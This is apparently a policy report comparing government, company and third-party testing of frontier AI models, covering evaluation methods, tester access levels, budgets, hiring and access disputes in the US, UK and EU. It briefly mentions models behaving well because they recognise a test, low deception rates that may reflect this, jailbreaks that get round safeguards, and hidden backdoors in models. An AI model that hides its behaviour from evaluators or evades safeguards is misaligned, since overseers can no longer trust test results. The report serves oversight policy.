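# In-house government AI testing versus testing by AI companies: cost, capability, capture and accountability

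## How AI models are tested and who can be given the job

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they are built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies. The skills that make such a model useful to a programmer or a chemist may also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, so companies run evaluations before they release one. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Someone then uses the results and other evidence to make a risk assessment, a judgement of how likely and severe the harms are. Someone then chooses mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk, such as a safeguard, an access limit or a later release date.

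People outside the company can do some of this work. The United States and the United Kingdom employ staff who test models, and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research test them by agreement with the developers. European Union law requires companies to test their models and lets officials check the work. Governments are still choosing among these options, and the choice is easier to think about when testing is divided into separate jobs.

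### From training to release

Before a company can find out whether its new model would help an attacker break into a hospital's network, someone has to design the evaluation. They must decide what would count as dangerous, such as enabling a beginner to carry out the attack or helping an expert work ten times faster, and then find or build tasks that would reveal it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, lists the main kinds of model test. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Adversarial testing goes further by having experts try to provoke harmful output, either from the outside or with extra tools and a view of the model's internals. Studies of the model's effects on people are broader still. They include uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous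 task with the model than without it.

Running the evaluation is a separate job, and even a ready-made benchmark can take a lot of engineering. For the hospital tasks, the testers would probably build a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. The same model can score quite differently with a better scaffold. Testers may also want a "helpful-only" copy of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because they can't see what a model could have done if it refuses.

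Someone then has to interpret the score. If the model fails the hospital tasks, it may lack the skill, it may have refused, or the testers may have prompted it badly. A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. Interpretation also needs a threshold, such as how much hacking skill is too much. The US government has taken on that question for cyber capabilities. Under the White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered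 frontier models".

The next step is to choose mitigations. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or screen prompts and answers with classifiers, smaller programs that sort harmful text from harmless. It can also release the model to a few trusted users first, or withhold it altogether. Each option reduces the company's sales or the model's usefulness, which is one reason it matters who decides.

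Checking that the mitigations work is a different job from choosing them. A company can list its filters, but a tester will also want to know how many harmful requests get past them and how many harmless ones they block. Charnock and colleagues also warn about companies that report results only with the safeguards switched on. Such results can make a system look safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. A sound assessment of the hospital risk therefore needs to test both the model without its safeguards and the safeguards themselves. Even then, the company may go on changing the model during the weeks of testing and release a slightly different version from the one tested.

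Someone has to watch for incidents after a model is released. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their models and the surrounding software, and as users change their behavior. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them fail, and new reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They add that a model can do harm without reaching the public, because companies use their own systems internally. Monitoring should therefore begin when staff start using the model for work, which may be well before release.

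### How much the tester gets to see

What testers can find depends heavily on what the company gives them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine access and information into three levels, which they propose as a common vocabulary for companies, evaluators and policymakers.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the company discloses | Where it might suit |
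|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only ("black-box") | Send prompts and read the output, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The basics, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals, and train the model further on the tester's own data | Also its test methods and the error rates of its filters | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
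| Full access ("white-box") | Also view and alter the model's internal states, and inspect the filters directly | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and the detailed make-up of the training data | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

The argument for going beyond prompts is that nobody can try them all. A tester who sees only a model's answers samples a tiny part of what it might do, and the result depends on how skilfully the tester writes prompts. Fine-tuning (further training) can reveal a skill the model has learned to withhold, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. Altering a model's internals has uncovered behaviour that prompting missed.

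Companies have reasons to limit testers' access to their models. A tester who sees a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and one with full access might in an extreme case recover the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on site. That seems plausible, though their argument relies a good deal on practice in other industries, and they concede that some of the privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

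Time is the clearest limit on testing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a compliance guide that developers can choose to sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they rely on existing tools and find the obvious problems.

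Some of what matters can't be learned from the model itself, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also read governance records, see how a company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. They define four levels of assurance, from heavy reliance on the company's own statements to an audit that could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even an outsider with generous access in 2026 still has to take some things on trust.

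### Three arrangements, and how to mix them

A government can test AI models in-house with its own staff. It can leave evaluation and mitigation to the company that builds the model, which is called firm-led testing. Or it can rely on an outside evaluator, which is neither the developer nor the government.

Companies know their own product and already hold the evidence. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at that point, but judged them unlikely to be enough, partly because people who assess themselves may be more forgiving. Government testers can hold security clearances and legal mandates, and they work under public scrutiny, though public bodies tend to be slow to move money and staff. For outside evaluators, it matters a lot who picks them. Stein and colleagues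 reason that an auditor chosen by the company has a motive to be lenient to get the next contract, while one appointed by a public body has a motive to do good work. They call this an idealised picture and say that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, for instance from consulting on the side.

Older industries seldom give one party the whole job of auditing. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and they find that different parties handle different steps. In the cybersecurity of US nuclear plants, all parties help to develop the audit, public bodies and the operators' own staff collect the evidence, and only public bodies judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses only the auditors. Stein and colleagues did not measure which division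 of work catches more problems.

AI testing is already divided in similar ways. In one case, METR ran and interpreted its own tests of an OpenAI model, but relied on OpenAI's attestation that the findings did not contradict the company's internal results. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would divide the work differently. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have independent organisations run the tests and the government act on the results.

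AI companies may test their models because the law requires it or under self-regulation, and the same staff may run the same tests in both cases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the serious risks they find, or face fines. Developers that decline to sign the Code of Practice still have these duties. Under self-regulation, firms write, apply and enforce their own rules. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is an example, since Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the US approach as self-regulatory.

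Bringing in an outsider does not by itself change that. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the pledges remain voluntary. In delegation, by contrast, a regulator assigns part of its own checking to the firm or a third party but keeps formal authority, including the power to take the work back.

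### Three government bodies

The US testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Carvao, 2025), and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the Commerce Department and can only ask developers to cooperate. Its work with them is based on "voluntary agreements", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

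The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it relies on companies' permission to test models before release.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024. The office can compel developers to cooperate because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its developer. The Commission has been able to enforce those demands since 2 August 2026.

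On paper, the American government can only ask developers for access. The June 2026 executive order invites them to give it access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, and expressly authorises no mandatory licence. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, a White House request is harder to refuse than the order's text suggests. The American centre's footing also appears less secure than that of its British and European counterparts, since in June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

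### Capability, capture and accountability

Besides cost, these arrangements can be compared on capability, capture and accountability. Capability is a tester's practical ability to find what matters, and it depends on skills, access, computing power and time. A team of excellent programmers without a biologist cannot tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, however much time it has.

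Capture means steering a public or supposedly independent body towards the interests of those it should check. Two former officials said that officials at CAISI, the US centre for AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the centre could now alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Other observers think the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

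Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the same centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress can judge the answer and can impose consequences because it controls the budget. Outsiders can struggle to tell accountability from capture, because a testing centre that reports to the president's staff answers more directly to an elected official but is also easier for that official to steer.

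## What it takes to staff and fund a government testing body

A government that wants its own testers has to compete with AI companies to hire them. The American centre, CAISI, has had little money for this. It received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Whether that is enough depends on how much it costs to employ a tester and how many the government needs.

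### The price of a tester

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published an estimate of how many staff the centre would need for each job that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had given it in July 2025, and how much this would cost.

The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, which was the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The institute multiplies this by 1.8, because NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, spends about $1.78 on its internal operations for every dollar of salary. One employee therefore costs about $350,000 a year. The institute adds 10% for other overhead. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, which bring in outside specialists, and 8% for computing.

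A rule of thumb follows from those steps. The formula and the headcounts are arithmetic on the institute's percentages, not figures of its own:

annual cost ≈ number of staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

Each employee costs about $454,000 a year, so $10 million pays for about 22 people. The institute estimates that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Those budgets would pay for about 57 and 185 people, respectively.

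The institute thinks that with $26 million the centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models. The tests would cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber vulnerabilities, and propaganda or hidden backdoors in Chinese models. The centre could also write baseline standards, do some research on foreign AI and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would have little time to advise intelligence agencies on what to look for abroad. It could not help companies protect their models from theft or write responses to AI incidents into industry standards.

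With $84 million, the centre could do everything in the plan. Much of the extra money would pay for running more kinds of tests more often. The centre would also help set up a body through which banks, utilities and similar companies could warn one another of attacks that use AI.

In this model, designing tests costs more than running them. Developing evaluations and standards takes $24.6 million of the larger budget, while monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations takes $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million goes to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing AI experts into government. These four items total $52 million, and support staff, overhead, contracts and computing make up the rest.

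The institute's figures don't quite add up to its total. If the $52 million is all staff cost, it pays for about 149 people. Adding one support worker for every six of them, the most generous ratio the institute mentions, and then adding the percentages brings the total to about $79 million. The institute describes its total as "up to" $84 million, so the gap of about $5 million may only be a margin for error.

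NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* provides a better check on the rule of thumb. It requests an extra $16.05 million for the centre and lists 34 new positions, compared with the 35 that the rule gives.

That match is partly luck, because NIST would spend the money differently. It plans to pay 31 of the 34 new employees either $143,913 or $169,279, well below the institute's $195,200. It also expects the posts to be vacant for an average of a quarter of the first year, so the money would cover about 25 full-time years of work. Salaries and benefits account for $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Research contracts, outside services, equipment and utilities account for most of the rest.

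The increase costs about $640,000 per person, counting staff by full-time years of work. NIST's AI programme as a whole, much of which lies outside the centre, costs about $680,000 per person in 2026. At those rates, $84 million would pay for 120 to 130 people and $10 million for about 15, so the rule of thumb is probably somewhat optimistic.

The institute admits some of the model's weaknesses. Using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. The institute also assumes that other agencies will share the work on weapons tests, and it sets aside few people for tests of general ability because companies already do those well. A centre that had to do either kind of testing on its own would need more staff.

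The $84 million budget allows about $5.7 million a year for computing, or $31,000 per employee, which looks low. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The institute's model includes no such setup cost. The right figure for computing depends on where the testing happens. If a company lets officials test its model on the company's own systems, the government needs fewer machines. But foreign developers are unlikely to do that for the American government, and classified tests may have to run on government computers.

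The institute also expects that a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free its designers for other work. But UK AISI's cyber team says in a 2026 job advertisement that it continuously builds more realistic practice networks for models to attack. If the American centre has to do the same, its largest expense will not shrink after the first few years.

### What governments spend now

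The American centre's $10 million is a ceiling, and NIST could lawfully spend less. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the instructions Congress attached to the 2026 budget. They reserve "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI, but only "up to" $10 million of it for the centre. The Institute for Progress puts the figure at $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre received across 2025 and 2026. Such a loan can pay for software or a short contract, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

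The White House's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a slide presentation from June, gives the proposed budget as $28 million. The centre's increase is the only one in the NIST request, which cuts the agency's quantum and biotechnology programmes by about a third each, so the administration seems to want a larger centre. But in November 2026, ABC News reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

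Some members of Congress think even the request is too small. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to put the centre into law, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. According to FedScoop, he had proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have voted for the amendment.

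| Annual sum | What it is | Staff it would pay for, by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the $10 million loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | The Institute for Progress's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | The White House request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | The Institute for Progress's fully equipped centre | 185 |
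| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | 220 |

The White House request is thus very close to the institute's figure for a limited centre. The institute points out that officials drew up the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were markedly better at hacking than earlier ones. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a later Institute for Progress paper, repeats the call for at least $84 million.

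NIST tells Congress that with the increase, the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. Each additional report would therefore cost about $4 million in the first year. This measure is crude, because the money also pays for tests whose results stay inside government, but it is the only one NIST offers for this money. The centre had stopped publishing such reports by August 2026.

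Britain spends far more on UK AISI than the United States spends on its centre. DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, planned to spend £69.0 million on the institute in the financial year 2025–26, £3 million more than it had first allotted (DSIT, 2026). It describes the sum as planned research spending and cautions that it is not a firm commitment. The sum is about $93 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026. ABC News puts the American centre's budget at an eighth of UK AISI's, though on DSIT's figure it is nearer a ninth.

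HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced in October an additional £120 million for the British institute. The announcement gives no period for the funding, which would add £40 million a year if spread over three years but nearly triple the institute's budget if spent in one.

It is harder to say how many people the British money pays for. DSIT (2026) counted 3,521 people on the department's own payroll in January 2026 but did not list the institute separately. By the American rule of thumb, £69 million would pay for about 200 staff, but this is only a guess at the scale because the rule is based on American pay and overheads.

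The EU AI Office differs from a testing centre because it has a law to enforce. When the European Commission set out the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff in five units. Only one unit was for AI safety, and the total included lawyers, economists and administrators. Comparing the office's full headcount with a testing centre's would therefore exaggerate how many of its staff test models. The Commission also made this plan two years before it could enforce its demands on developers.

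The Institute for Progress says the US centre would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as the UK does. This is a weak argument for a bigger budget, because testing a model takes about the same work whatever the size of the country. The fairer comparison is between the US centre's $10 million and the UK's $93 million, which is already a large gap.

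### From a budget to a team

Government testing bodies are slow to hire testers even when they have the money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the July hearing that recruiting for government is difficult in general and even harder for experts who evaluate models, because private companies would easily pay them more.

Pay is the first obstacle to staffing a government testing body. The best-paid AI scientists in NIST's 2027 request would earn $169,279. The ordinary pay scale stops at $195,200, and the Institute for Progress says senior researchers and team leaders would need more than that. NIST can exceed the cap through special categories for senior scientific staff and exemptions from the usual hiring rules. Even then, officials receive only a salary, while many people at AI companies also own shares or options that can be worth a great deal if the company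 does well.

Government pay ceilings are a bigger obstacle to hiring AI testers than the expense of matching private salaries, because a manager with plenty of money still can't offer more than the rules allow. LawAI, a legal research institute that studied how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, thinks that matching private pay for hundreds of specialists would be "prohibitively expensive" and probably impossible under existing ceilings. It seems to overstate the expense. If the centre paid each of 100 senior testers an extra $400,000 a year, the total would be $40 million, which is a lot for NIST but less than half the price of one F-35 fighter, going by the Institute for Progress's comparison.

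Candidates who accept the salary still face a slow hiring process. LawAI found that even the faster routes routinely take three to six months. This is partly because hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists, and agencies may compete for the same few people without knowing it.

Testers who will handle secrets also need a security clearance. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take from six months to over a year. If hiring and clearance ran one after the other, a new tester could wait nine to eighteen months before reading a classified threat report. In practice they may overlap, and some testing needs no clearance. The delay most affects the tests that only a government can do, such as those that draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

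Security clearance requirements also shrink the pool of candidates. Only US citizens can get the clearances this work often requires, and a significant share of AI experts in the United States are not citizens. LawAI adds that rules on past drug use disqualify or discourage some candidates, particularly those from Silicon Valley.

Federal conflict-of-interest rules can also make hiring harder. They may require a new official to sell shares in an AI company, and restrictions can continue after the person leaves government. Someone planning a thirty-year civil service career might accept this more readily than an engineer who intends to stay a year, and LawAI reports that the rules make short appointments unattractive. The rules exist for good reason, though, because movement between government and companies can bias the testing.

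A testing body also has to keep its staff, and the American centre has struggled to keep even its leaders. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

More departures may follow. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would supervise them. The three might well continue doing similar work. But if $10 million pays for about 22 people, losing three would remove roughly one in seven, and losing its most experienced members would hurt a small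 team more than that fraction suggests.

### How the British institute recruits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises salaries outside the framework that the British civil service uses for digital and technical jobs. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a normal civil service base with a technical allowance. At the highest level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605.

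The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into the employee's pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level, but contributes nothing on the allowance. The pension is therefore much smaller than in an ordinary civil service job with the same total salary.

The top British salary is about $194,500, slightly below the $195,200 at the top of the American scale. The allowance lets the institute pay a technical specialist twice what the civil service would normally offer at that grade, in a city where AI salaries are mostly lower than in San Francisco. The institute probably still loses people who care most about money.

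To compete for staff, the AI Security Institute advertises access to models before release, ample computing power, freedom to publish and a direct line to the prime minister's office. According to its *Careers* page, technical candidates take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The institute says it follows civil service requirements but does not insist on the rigid answer formats common in government interviews.

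The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. This is an advantage over an American body that needs citizens for cleared work, though vetting reduces it. According to the careers page, the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Applicants for the job advertised in August, in the team that tests hacking ability, should normally have lived in the country for five years. A researcher who has just moved from Toronto could join the institute but might have to wait years to work on some of its most sensitive tests.

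None of this guarantees that staff will stay. The careers page quotes praise from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it describes as the institute's former chief scientist and former research director. Turnover at that level is normal in research, and it has not left the institute without experienced staff, as changes of director might at the American centre. But any government that relies on people who could easily move to an AI company has to plan for some of them to leave.

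### Borrowing testers

Since permanent hiring is slow, governments can bring people in temporarily. Kratsios told the hearing that he wanted an organisation able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays also suit a field where practical knowledge goes out of date quickly.

American law makes it difficult for a government testing body to borrow staff from AI companies. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can take staff on secondment from a university or a non-profit and share the cost with their employer. The act excludes for-profit companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where much of the expertise is. An agency can instead appoint a private-sector expert as a consultant, but the consultant may not do work that regular employees already do. This restriction is awkward for a testing centre, which usually needs more people to do its regular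 work.

A third route, known as Schedule A, lets an agency give an outsider a wider range of work. It has no cost-sharing arrangement, so the expert would probably have to live on federal pay. LawAI suggests that Congress either create a new authority for AI security experts or open the secondment law to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. Either change would widen the pool of experts without raising the pay ceiling. A company that seconded an employee could make up the difference in pay, but the government's tester would then still be on a developer's payroll.

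LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear several groups of experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The government could also keep contractors on retainer, and with either approach most of the waiting would happen before the experts were needed.

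LawAI designed the corps for emergencies, such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. It might work as well or better for ordinary testing, which comes in bursts. When a developer gives testers less than a week with a new model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, virologists can help only if they already have clearance. In an emergency, however, the reservists' employers might be dealing with the same attack and refuse to let them go, a conflict that LawAI expects.

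A reserve would still leave a large gap. In the Institute for Progress's budget, designing evaluations and standards costs nearly twice as much as monitoring progress and running tests. Design takes months of continuous work by people who remember why the last version failed. Reservists could run a prepared test or help interpret a strange result, but they would need a permanent team to prepare the work. LawAI says that building permanent capacity matters too, and that most of its other proposals would not fill the gap on their own.

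The government could also place its testers outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* predicts that the Commerce Department will face "immense institutional challenges" in carrying out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and proposes a national AI laboratory. Contractors run most American national laboratories, so their scientists are not civil servants and the federal pay scale does not apply to them. A testing laboratory on that model could offer salaries closer to market rates. It would take longer to build than a secondment programme, and the government would have to write a contract that kept the results under its control.

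### Finding the money elsewhere

The centre could also get funds from sources other than Congress. The Institute for Progress suggests that the Commerce Department could move money from other parts of NIST or draw on a departmental fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation to take money from companies and philanthropists for fellowships and partnerships.

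Most of these would help only slightly. The one-off fund typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for the whole department, and a government can't sensibly use it to offer someone a career. Moving money inside NIST would mean taking it from laboratories whose funding the White House already wants to cut. According to Gates and Szakal, the 2027 request would reduce that funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

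Fees on AI companies could provide steadier funding. British regulators already collect fees from the industries they oversee. DSIT expected about £190 million in 2025–26 from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and about £100 million in fees through the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the cost of the $84 million centre equally, each would pay $14 million a year, a small sum for companies of their size.

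CAISI and UK AISI both depend on developers' cooperation. Charging developers a compulsory fee would require a law, and they could stop paying a voluntary one after an unwelcome finding. Even a compulsory fee can give developers influence over the testing body, and it would not solve the hiring problems caused by pay caps and security clearances.

Companies sometimes contribute in kind, which helps with computing costs. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will look for biological threats rather than test models, so the gift poses less of a conflict of interest than it would at UK AISI. If a testing institute came to rely on credits from the developers it tests, losing them would hurt it almost as much as a budget cut.

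### Letting AI do some of the work

AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, could reduce how many staff a government needs. The British advertisement says that frontier models can already "work independently for days with increasing reliability". It also lists willingness to use AI tools, including coding agents, as an advantage for applicants.

Several of the testing jobs that the Institute for Progress describes look suitable for AI agents. To find a model's highest ability, testers try many scaffolds and see which works best. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. An agent could try the scaffolds overnight and mark suspicious pages for a human to read in the morning.

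The savings would change how the budget is divided as much as its size. If agents let the $84 million centre do without one post in five, it would need 37 fewer people and free about $14 million a year. Much of this might go on running the agents. If all of it did, spending on computing would rise from $5.7 million to about $20 million, and the institute's 8% would be far too low. The centre would gain even if it saved no money, because it can buy computing time in a day but has to wait months for an engineer with security clearance.

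The remaining staff would have to be good enough to catch the agents' mistakes, so the centre would still need the senior people who are hardest to recruit. The agents would mostly run on models from the companies under test. A tester could use one company's model to examine another's, or check a sample of the agent's judgements by hand. For classified work, the government would also need a copy of the model on its own secure machines, and to get the best models it would again have to ask the developer.

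## What government testers can examine and what they have found

Government testers can look for dangers that a company's staff are not allowed to know about. Suppose a chemist with a security clearance has read how an old weapons programme solved a production problem. If a model suggests the same solution, she will recognise it, while a company tester without clearance might mark the answer as harmless. She also has no stake in the model being released on time.

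No single American agency holds all of this knowledge. CAISI works on evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, but NIST has it lead only unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA) does the classified work on hacking. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

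A public team can also compare models from different companies. Anthropic can test its own model for months, but it normally can't test an OpenAI model before its release. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. If it gives each one the same tasks and computing budget, it can notice when one behaves much worse than the rest. The model's own developer might take that behavior for normal.

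Foreign models are a third reason to have public testers. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so officials can run the models without asking permission. CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released its weights in June 2026. However, a government with no stake in one company's release may still care a lot about which country's companies succeed. NIST also expects CAISSI to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is the administration's term for superintelligence), so the centre isn't a neutral judge of foreign models.

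### Getting hold of a model

Officials need the developer's agreement to examine American models that aren't public yet. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements with NIST in 2024, covering their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other frontier companies. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time the two older agreements had been updated.

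Executive Order 14409, issued by the White House in June 2026, added a separate route for government access to models that do well on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. It offers the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. An earlier outline of the order suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

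Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the agency might not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in the article of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Without the developer's help, however, the NSA would presumably have to test the public version with its safeguards on. The assessment would then come after the model's release, though it was meant to come before.

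It is unclear what access testers get under the order. The White House said in August that it had finished the detailed framework on time but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own adversarial tests. That would go beyond answers-only access, but outsiders cannot check whether testers also get a helpful-only copy.

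The review also covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This seems backwards in one respect, because a check before release matters more for open models. OpenAI can switch off a closed model after a bad finding, but no company can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

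The order sets no penalty for declining, but a developer might still hesitate to do so. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export-control power to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted its directive on 30 June after 18 days of private negotiation. Five Democratic senators gave this account in a letter, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

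OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Neither account says that the company it covers had refused testing. But both companies learned that the government could interrupt a release without a testing law, which makes the 30-day offer look less optional. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require 21 days' access.

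UK AISI has no comparable power behind it, and in September 2026 it lost access to several important models. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the British until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. Politico quoted a senior US official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that British officials feared only Washington would review frontier models.

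That fear was a little premature, since UK AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But the British arrangement needs permission from both the company and a foreign government, and more staff or better tests in London wouldn't change that.

### What the tests have found

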